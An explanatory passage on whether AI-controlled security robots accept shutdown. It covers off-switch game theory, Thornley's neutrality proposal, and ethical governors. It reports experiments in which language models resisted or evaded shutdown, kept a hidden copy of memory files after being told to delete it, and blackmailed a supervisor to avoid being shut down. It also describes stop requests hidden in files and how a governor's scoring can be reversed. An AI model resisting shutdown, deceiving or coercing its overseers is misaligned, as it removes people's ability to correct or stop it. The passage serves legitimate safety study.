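- Deferring to a supervisor who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

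Deferring serves the robot's goal best because the supervisor approves the good detentions and blocks the bad ones, which would otherwise cost 4 points on average. The robot therefore leaves its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the supervisor always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

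Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose this one makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20), which simplifies to 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third.

| Supervisor's error rate | Value of deferring | Best option for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Defer |
| 10% | 6.8 | Defer |
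| 25% | 5 | Defer |
| 33.3% | 4 | Defer or act alone |
| 50% | 2 | Act alone |

If the supervisor is right only 50% of the time, her decision carries no information about the suspect. The robot would then have as much reason to guard against her shutting it down as against a random power failure.

A robot can be right to override a poor supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the child switch it off. A guard robot should likewise give little weight to a suspect who shouts "stop". But a robot with this ability can also discount its owner's orders if it underestimates how reliable the owner is.

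### What the result depends on

The threshold is one third only if the robot puts the probability of guilt at 80%. At 95% it falls to about 9.5%, and at 99% to about 2%. A robot that is completely certain would do better to ignore any supervisor who might be wrong.

That is a problem if the robot is overconfident. Suppose it puts the probability of guilt at 99%, when only 80% of such suspects are guilty, and the supervisor errs 5% of the time. Deferring to her would yield 7.4 on average. But the robot calculates that it will do better without her, so it detains everyone and averages 4. It bypasses her even though it has the right goal.

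Neth gives the example of a digital assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will not reflect what she really wants, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Designers adopted uncertainty about goals because the right goal is hard to write down. Neth argues that giving the robot the right starting beliefs about what people want is presumably just as hard.

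A robot may also ask its supervisor and then ignore the answer. If the supervisor in the detention example errs 40% of the time and says no, the probability of guilt falls only from 80% to about 73%. Detaining the suspect is still worth about +1.8, so the robot would detain him anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this because in their game the supervisor's refusal switches the robot off. To get the same result in practice, an owner has to enforce the refusal in hardware rather than rely on the robot to follow it.

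The supervisor also needs enough information to judge the robot's plans. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may have a reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if they have different information. A supervisor looking at one camera image may not know that the suspect dropped a knife a minute ago. The original game also leaves out the effect of delay. If the suspect might leave while the supervisor decides, and this lowers the value of deferring by one point, the tolerable error rate drops from one third to one quarter.

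Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, which assumes that the supervisor's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Later work has extended the model, which still depends on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

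Too much uncertainty, however, makes a robot less useful. A robot that had no idea what its supervisor wanted could not choose which actions to propose, and one that had some idea but was still too unsure would ask its supervisor about every jogger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

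The game explains why a well-designed robot might accept correction, but it does not describe today's security robots. Knightscope's robots hand over to a human analyst because the company wrote the procedure that way, not because the robots calculate that they should. A planner trained to reduce alarms would not fit the model either, because its goal is to lower the alarm count, not to do what the supervisor wants.

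### Thornley's proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a safeguard that would work even if training gave the robot the wrong goal. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

His 2024 theorems show why this is hard. An agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Only exact indifference is safe, and it is rare. For example, if a robot is indifferent between a short patrol and a long one, a slight improvement to the long patrol, such as one more door to check, makes the robot prefer it and gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown. If the short patrol is improved instead, the robot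 has a reason to seek shutdown.

The theorems assume that a small improvement always breaks a tie. Thornley proposes training agents for which this is false. In his ice cream example, someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The chips make the mint better, but not better than pistachio. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

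Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything the agent does until someone shuts it down. A POST robot would prefer a two-hour patrol that checks thirty doors to one that checks twenty. It would have no preference between either of these and a three-hour patrol, even one that checked a hundred doors. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent has a preference if it always picks the same option and lacks one if it picks at random.

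Thornley gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips. The same numbers work for a robot that searches rooms and whose operator wants to switch it off. If the robot resists, it searches one fewer room because resisting takes time, but a late shutdown becomes much more likely.

| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 room (probability 0.9) | 3 rooms (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
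| Resist shutdown | 0 rooms (probability 0.1) | 2 rooms (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of rooms resists shutdown, because resisting gives an expected 1.8 rooms and allowing it gives 1.2. A POST robot compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one room instead of none if the shutdown comes early, and three instead of two if it comes late. Allowing it is better in both cases, so the robot allows it. Thornley calls this neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

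To train such an agent, the designers lower its reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to vary the length at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, apply this method to simple game-playing agents and to language models. Thorstad reports that agents trained this way to collect coins in small grid worlds came close to the best possible scores, both for neutrality and for collecting coins in whatever time they had. A grid world is much simpler than a car park, so these results are evidence that the method can work, but they don't show that it would work in a robot.

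### Objections to the proposal

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would not resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent never treats any length as impossible. Obeying a stop order might make an early shutdown 99% likely and ignoring it might make it 1% likely, but every length remains possible either way. The agent therefore compares obeying with ignoring the order at each length, as in the table.

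Others worry that incomplete preferences are unstable. A trader can lead some agents with such preferences through a series of swaps that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers think sticking to the plan would be irrational, but a designer only needs an agent that can do it.

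Thorstad objects that neutral agents are less useful. In one of the grid worlds, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipates the comparison and points out that this reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers freedom to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between game lengths. Even if this makes the agent consistent, its owner still gets fewer coins.

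Making a guard robot neutral about being shut down could make it less useful, depending on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counts, the robot would not go out of its way to reach the charger. The owner could have a fixed schedule handle charging instead of the planner. The loss seems acceptable if a human guard can replace the robot within the hour, but less so if the robot has to guard a remote site alone.

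The guarantee is also limited because Thornley's proof covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. A robot whose normal route passes through a basement without a signal might lose nothing by being there when someone orders it to park. Neutrality would not stop it from going there, although the robot would not make a detour to get there.

Thornley addresses only shutdown, not other parts of corrigibility such as repairing a broken shutdown button. A neutral robot with a bad goal would still park facing the wall or detain the wrong person, and it would continue until somebody noticed and switched it off.

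## Experiments on resistance to shutdown

One experiment has tested the argument for shutdown resistance on a patrolling robot. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, described it in its *Technical Report*, published in February 2026. The group gave a large language model control of a robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. The model saw through the dog's camera and sent the dog movement commands. A big red button in the room was labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would make the robot shut down at its next action.

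In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown. The model resisted in 2 of 100 simulated trials when Palisade Research explicitly instructed it to allow shutdown.

With only ten trials, the physical robot's true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (at 95% confidence), so the results do not show that the model resisted less in a real room than in simulation. The effect of the instruction is much clearer, because a fall from 52 to 2 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining rate of resistance is uncertain, plausibly between about 0.2% and 7%.

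The robot dog is the closest recorded case to a self-directed rogue security robot. When its operator tried to stop it in the ordinary way, the model controlling it resisted, and neither a fault nor an intruder caused this. But the researchers had set up the room and the software so that the model could resist.

### What the model needed in order to resist

The robot dog still had a task to finish, as almost any patrol robot does. An owner can reduce the conflict between finishing a task and being shut down by setting shorter tasks, such as one round of the building, and stopping the robot between them.

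The model also had warning of the shutdown and time to respond, because the button was in view and the shutdown took effect only at the next action. Commercial patrol robots carry cameras to detect people approaching, so a planner connected to those cameras could often detect a guard reaching for the switch. A stop that takes effect immediately would leave the planner no time to respond.

The condition that varies most between robots is the model's access to the software that carries out the shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, points out that a model's output becomes an action only when a program runs it. Palisade's model could affect the dog's shutdown software, but a planner limited to a fixed list of movements could not, however much its output favoured staying on.

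*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) gives an example of such a list. Its test planner, which used instructions similar to those for Unitree's Go2 robot dog, had 25 functions, including going to a place, watching a target, alerting a human and stopping. None of them edits a file, but the list also includes pushing things, unplugging devices and "any other action", so its safety depends partly on how the underlying software handles unusual requests. Other designs give the model more freedom. Huang and colleagues describe a translation step that can turn a model's plan into calls to ready-made functions, direct motor commands or Python scripts. A planner whose scripts run on the robot's main computer is much closer to Palisade's dog.

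At least one commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, has had that kind of access, as DARKNAVY researchers showed by attacking its language model. Their attack does not show that the model would use this access unprompted.

When someone stops a commercial patrol robot with a language-model planner, the robot would usually have an unfinished task and could often see the person. Its owner should ask the manufacturer whether the planner can change files or run commands on the computer that handles shutdown. If the planner cannot, or if the stop control works without that computer, the robot cannot resist in the way the robot dog in the experiment did.

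### Thirteen models and a maths test

The robot experiment followed a much larger study in software. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and went on to answer more questions.

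According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the message also said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

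The highest rate of resistance in the study despite an instruction not to interfere was 97%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* also attributes this rate to Grok 4, and reports that it rose from 93% when the researchers made the instruction stricter. Grok 4's rates of 2% and 97% probably differ because the instruction appeared in different places. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

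In these tests, the instruction to allow shutdown worked least well when it was among the developer's standing instructions. This surprised the researchers, because OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users'. The result matters for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put a rule such as "always allow shutdown" in the standing instructions.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, shows that models differ widely in how often they resist shutdown. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without an instruction to allow shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction. OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 47% of tests even when the instruction said to allow shutdown with tasks unfinished. Grok 3's successor usually resisted, so an owner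 cannot assume that a robot will still accept shutdown after its manufacturer replaces its model.

Thorstad thinks the study shows less than it seems to. It used a single task, no trial involved significant harm, and much of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from Grok 4. He suggests reading most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the trials in which users clearly told the models to allow shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and a robot's owner may not think to give it.

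### Self-preservation or unclear orders?

A model that gets round a shutdown might be trying to survive, or it might have been given conflicting instructions, one to finish the maths and one to accept shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a July 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, argues that conflicting instructions are the better explanation.

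The team rebuilt the maths test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version. It used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if its next step triggered the shutdown.

| What the model was told | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
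| Complying takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

Outside the 7%, many of Gemini's actions were attempts to submit its answers early or save its work, not to sabotage the shutdown. In a third of the episodes where it failed to comply, Gemini considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. That share rose to 89% when it had advance warning. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 samples.

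In October 2025, after repeating its tests with instructions it considered unambiguous, Palisade still found that some models resisted shutdown. According to Live Science, the researchers said that neither unclear instructions nor survival behaviour could fully explain the resistance. They thought it most likely that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, teaches some models to put finishing the task above following instructions carefully. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising post from December 2025, describes models as learning to "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt.

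Differences between the two teams' prompts explain part of their disagreement. In DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's own, which instructed the model to keep calling the command that would trigger the shutdown. The DeepMind team had noticed that Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown.

A participant in a project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reproduced both results in December 2025 using Palisade's code. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. This helps confirm that the effect of the wording does not depend on who runs the experiment, but only one model was tested, and zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true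 rate of up to about 3%.

### Which observations separate the explanations

In the most telling test, the maths was already finished, and all three models complied every time. A model with the goal of staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. The result fits both the ambiguity explanation and Palisade's idea of a learned habit of finishing tasks, since under either one a model has no reason to stay on once the work is done.

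Threatening a model's existence has had mixed effects on its resistance to shutdown. In Palisade's July 2025 tests, models resisted substantially more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Palisade noted that the prompt was unrealistic and that the models probably recognised it as fiction. DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model made no difference, but DeepMind also told the model clearly that shutdown took priority.

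One reader of Palisade's post tested three OpenAI models with a prompt that described the test as a scoring exercise, in which the model would earn points if the shutdown happened once it had received notice. Each model avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs, and in at most 2 of 100 when the reader added a threat similar to Palisade's "never run again" line. If the models had a strong drive to survive, a change in the scoring should not have overridden it so easily. However, the reader had adjusted the prompt's wording by testing it on two of the models, so their low rates are partly a result of that tuning.

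Ambiguity does not easily explain the resistance that remained when the wording was clear. The instruction to allow a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task" seems clear, yet codex-mini sometimes carried on. A habit of finishing tasks would explain this. The habit could also determine what a model does with ambiguous orders, so the two explanations are compatible. A weak preference for staying on could exist alongside both, and the DeepMind team agrees that its test is too noisy to rule one out. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for such a preference in inconsistencies between a model's decisions, which avoids some of the confusion that a shutdown message creates.

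In comments on the DeepMind post, one critic objected that the team had set aside the worrying part, which is that a model that blocks its shutdown to finish its work is behaving as the theory of shutdown resistance predicts. The reply was that the source of the goal matters. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, the same instructions can give priority to shutdown. If training has given it a goal that it carries from one job to the next, a sentence in the prompt may not be enough. Both sides have a point, and these maths tests don't show which kind of goal a future planner will have.

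### What the dispute means for an owner

An ambiguous order or a learned habit can make a robot resist shutdown. The result is the same for the person pressing the button, but what the owner can do about it depends on the cause.

If the problem is ambiguity, better instructions will mostly solve it, but security work involves a lot of ambiguity. An owner might reasonably tell a robot to stop anyone from tampering with it and also to shut down when a guard presses its button. The robot's planner could then classify a plain-clothes guard reaching for the button as either a tamperer or someone authorised to shut it down. The owner would have to specify which order takes priority, how the robot should recognise an authorised person and what it should do to comply. The DeepMind team calls this accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

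If training has taught the model to put the task first, instructions help less reliably. The manufacturer would need to change the training, or the owner would need a way to stop the robot even if the model does not comply. *The Law of Stop* observes that even a firm instruction is only one of the factors that affect what the model does.

Even a low rate of resistance matters to an owner who stops robots often. If the 2% rate in Palisade's simulation carried over to a fleet of fifteen robots, each stopped once a day, there would be about one case of resistance every three days. Nobody has shown that the rate carries over, and *The Law of Stop* notes that there are no real-world base rates for this behaviour.

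### Tests of newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a broader software test. Thornley, whose proposal for neutral agents appeared earlier, is a co-author. The team took records of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop at some point in each record, and recorded what a model did next. The seven models included GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of bug fixes and one of command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2), and from recorded sessions with real software developers.

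When the models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator, they failed to comply in 0.8% of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tests.

These rates are much lower than Grok 4's in the maths test, but Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model stops when asked, not whether it would tamper with a shutdown mechanism within its reach. They also counted as failures some responses that hardly amount to resistance. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the failures with a recorded reason were cases where the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown.

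Other failures also fit the idea that models put the task first. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. When told in another request that the task's budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, Kimi treated this as a reason to work faster. A patrol robot could make the same mistake by hurrying to finish its round after a low-battery warning.

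The wording of the stop request also mattered. In the developer sessions, a plain request to stop now failed most often, 2.7% of the time, while an emergency halt from a "human overseer" failed only 0.4% of the time. For Qwen, the plain request failed 18.2% of the time. A guard in a hurry is more likely to use the plain request than the emergency wording.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid stop requests in files and database results that the models read while working. The correct response was to ignore these requests. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

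| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden stop request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

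Models that stop readily for the operator tend also to stop for an impostor if they cannot check who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored almost every hidden request, but it failed to stop for 23% of the openly delivered ones. Some of these failures may be sensible caution towards unsigned messages. The signature check suggests that authentication can make a guard robot easier for its owner to stop and harder for a burglar to stop.

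A model may answer differently when it recognises a test, as seems to have happened in the maths puzzle. The developer sessions are more convincing because two other AI models, which judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, gave them an average score of 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Some models still failed to stop in these sessions, so an artificial-looking test cannot explain all the resistance.

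Clear instructions to accept shutdown have also failed in at least one newer case. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini ran an autonomous online agent with instructions to "comply gracefully" if its operator ordered a shutdown. When the operator asked it to wrap up its work, the model wrote, "I can't risk being deleted", and copied its memory files to a public site. After the operator told it to take the public copy down, it kept a hidden one.

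This looks more like self-preservation than anything in the maths test, because the model acted to save itself rather than to finish the work. But it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and give no rate for this one. The model may also have been role-playing a rebellious agent, since the scenario was based on a real incident in which an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

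A robot that talks to its operator could also try to stop the operator from ordering a shutdown. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes, a Claude 4 model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on this kind of test. They also found that suppressing a later Claude model's internal signs of recognising a test raised its rate of blackmail from 0% to about 7%, so a model can pass partly because it notices that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues' method would miss this kind of resistance, because a model that talked its operator out of asking it to shut down would score as fully compliant.

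Nobody appears to have repeated the robot-dog experiment with the models in these 2026 studies or with newer ones. Before putting a robot into service, an owner could run a simple version by pressing the stop button during test patrols while the robot's cameras can see the button. About 300 presses without resistance would give 95% confidence that the robot resists less than 1% of the time. The owner would have to repeat the test whenever the manufacturer changed the model.

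## Governors that veto a robot's actions

If a planner may not obey every stop request, the robot's owner can add a governor, a separate component that examines each action the rest of the robot proposes and can veto or replace it. The governor can be a short set of rules even when the planner is a neural network too large for anyone to analyse fully. Slocombe and Dennis consider this a main reason to separate the two, because the governor can stay simple and predictable however complex the rest of the robot becomes.

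### Where a governor sits and what it blocks

A governor can filter all the possible actions before the robot's planner runs and pass on only the permitted ones, or it can run beside the planner and approve or reject each action the planner proposes. Slocombe and Dennis point out that filtering every action in advance takes a lot of computing. Checking only the proposed actions takes less, but an intruder can remove that check and still have a working robot.

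They also ask which stage of an action a governor blocks. In their terms, a machine conceives of an action that is one possible solution to a problem, desires the action if it is the preferred solution, and performs the action by carrying it out. Suppose a guard robot has to keep an intruder from leaving and could do so by slamming a door on his arm. If the governor blocks conceiving, that option never appears. If it blocks desiring, the option appears but ranks too low to be chosen. If it blocks performing, the planner chooses the option but the governor does not pass the command to the motors.

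Most governors in real research work alongside the planner and only stop actions from being carried out. They don't change how the planner ranks its options, so after a veto it may search for another way to reach the same result. Thornley's training method instead aims to change the ranking itself.

### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor" in 2009. According to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, researchers generally credit it as the first working example of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin designed it for armed drones, but the same steps could check a guard robot's use of force:

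1. The drone's control software proposes an attack.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
3. A constraint module compares these statements with two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and obligations come from the orders alone. The attack can go ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and an obligation calls for it.
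4. If the attack fails this check, the governor vetoes it and reports the reason to the planning software and the operator.
5. If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and positions for the combination that would do the least harm to bystanders and buildings. If even that harm is too great for the importance of the target, it vetoes the attack after all.

The third step sets a cautious default, because an attack that no rule forbids still does not happen unless a rule requires it.

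Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor vetoed the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi nearby. The governor rejected every option that would damage either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. Even when the governor works as designed, the least harmful option it permits can still kill a bystander.

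The team assumed that the drone could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war". Dennis and Fisher note that the test scenarios supplied this information from the start. The tests show that the rules give the intended answer when the facts are right, but getting the facts right is a much harder problem.

### Simulating each action first

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor with a "consequence engine". As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the engine simulates each action the robot could take, along with the likely movements of nearby people and robots. It scores each predicted result by how close people come to danger, how close the robot comes to danger and how close the robot gets to its goal. The robot then takes the action with the highest weighted total.

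Slocombe and Dennis reproduce the rule behind this. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, it can take any safe action. Otherwise, it must take the action whose predicted outcome is least unsafe for the human. Doing nothing is one of the options, so the rule also covers harm the robot could prevent.

The first version of the governor ran on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and evaluated every possible action on a floor divided into sections. For practical reasons, a later version on Nao humanoids compared only a few options supplied by the robot's ordinary controller. If all of those options are bad, the governor can only choose the least bad one. Slocombe and Dennis describe a variant by Paul Bremner and colleagues in which the governor can reject all the options and make the controller search for more.

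### A person walking towards a live cable

Suppose a guard robot has orders to stay at a gate. A woman looking at her phone is six metres from a live cable and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, so she will reach it in four seconds.

A governor of Arkin's type checks only the actions that the planner proposes. If the robot has orders to stay where it is, the planner proposes standing still, even if the evidence module correctly reports that a person is approaching a live cable. If the prohibitions cover only what the robot does to people, standing still breaks none of them, so the governor allows it. Arkin's original governor would not have checked this proposal, because it reviews only lethal actions.

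The owner could add an obligation to warn anyone close to a hazard. A governor that can only veto would then reject standing still, but the planner or operator would have to find an acceptable alternative within four seconds. Slocombe and Dennis mention designs in which the governor can require an obligatory action, and such a governor could play the warning itself.

A governor of Winfield's type would simulate each option. If the robot stays silent at its post, the woman reaches the cable. If it calls out, she stops, provided she listens. If it drives into her path, she stops, but the robot has left its post. Calling out and blocking her path are equally safe in the simulation, so the score for the robot's own goal decides between them, and the robot calls out.

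That choice depends on an assumption about how she will react. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) assumed for their own version of the engine that a person always follows the robot's directions. If the woman is wearing headphones, the robot should block her path instead.

The robot has little time to calculate if it is to block her path. Suppose it is three metres from a point on her path two metres short of the cable. At a K5's top speed, it reaches that point in about 2.2 seconds, and she reaches it in about 2.7. Vanderelst and Winfield's engine ran roughly once a second, so a robot using it could lose its half-second lead before it started to move.

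If the robot leaves the gate, it disobeys the order to hold, but it is not rogue as long as the owner authorised this exception and the robot returns when told to. Murderbot broke a similar order to save the miner, but nobody had authorised it.

### One changed line of code

A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm her. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this with two Nao humanoid robots, one standing in for a human and the other acting as its assistant. One of two buttons earned a reward and the other a penalty, and only the assistant knew which was which.

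About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the "human" was heading for from the direction of its movement. It then simulated five options, which were to do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. For each option, the software gave both robots a score based on how far from the wrong button they would end up:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

*d* is the distance in metres. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. One line of code then determined whose score counted.

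| Score to maximise | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| The human's | Pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere |
| Its own | Went to the right button itself, even if this blocked the human |
| The human's, with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield call the three versions ethical, egoistic and aggressive. The result follows almost directly from the formula, and they say it is hardly surprising. But it shows that someone could reverse a governor's purpose without giving the robot any new ability. In the cable example, a minus sign would make the robot prefer whichever option brought the woman closest to the cable. The experiment does not show how easily a real person would be misled, because the "human" was also a robot programmed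 to follow directions.

### Is a separate module a weakness?

The conference version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), describes three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits users. A user or support engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. A hacker could also change the rules, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk. They argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. Slocombe and Dennis summarise the objection by calling the module a single point of failure.

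Supporters of a separate module reply that it is also the only part anyone can verify. Dennis and Fisher want one component to gather evidence and another to reason about it, so that engineers can check the reasoning without first solving perception. Engineers can do this by model checking, in which software examines every state a program can reach instead of testing a sample. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified the first consequence engine this way, after converting its scores into logical comparisons of how bad an outcome is and who suffers it. Dennis, Fisher and others also verified that a program for unmanned aircraft would pick a plan that broke an ethical principle only if every alternative was worse. If the same principles were spread through a neural network, nobody would have a comparable set of rules to check.

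Verification finds mistakes in a robot's rules but does not stop anyone from changing them later. The owner also needs to know that the robot is running the code the engineers verified. Vanderelst and Winfield considered having the robot check its rules against a secure server. A robot that fails this check is disabled in the 2016 version of their proposal, but carries on without explicit ethics in the 2018 version. A burglar who can jam a guard robot's connection would benefit either way, but disabling the robot is safer for bystanders. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that such measures would deter a determined hacker, who could steal the keys.

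In the 2016 version, they still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation governed their use. By the 2018 version, they had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

The objection is stronger against Winfield's design than against a plain veto. A consequence engine chooses among actions, so reversing its score would make it select harmful ones. Reversing a veto would let harmful actions through, but the planner would still have to propose them. An intruder with root access to the main computer, like those who took over Unitree's robots, may not need to alter the governor if commands can reach the motors without it. A governor is therefore most useful on a separate computer that every motor command must pass through.

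### Rules in ordinary language

Arkin's and Winfield's governors need someone to express each rule in logic or numbers. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm people, into a robot because the laws "are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) wrote "constitutions" for robots, which are rules of behaviour in ordinary language that go at the start of a model's prompt.

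The researchers generated many of the rules automatically. They gave a model a real photograph of a home or office, and it suggested a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change. The first model then wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for the new scene, along with rules to exclude the bad ones. The researchers also generated written scenarios from hospital injury reports.

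The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise undesirable instructions. It contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 items. In one example, the model has to decide whether telling a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on violates the constitution. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that it did, cited the relevant rule and suggested turning off the stove first.

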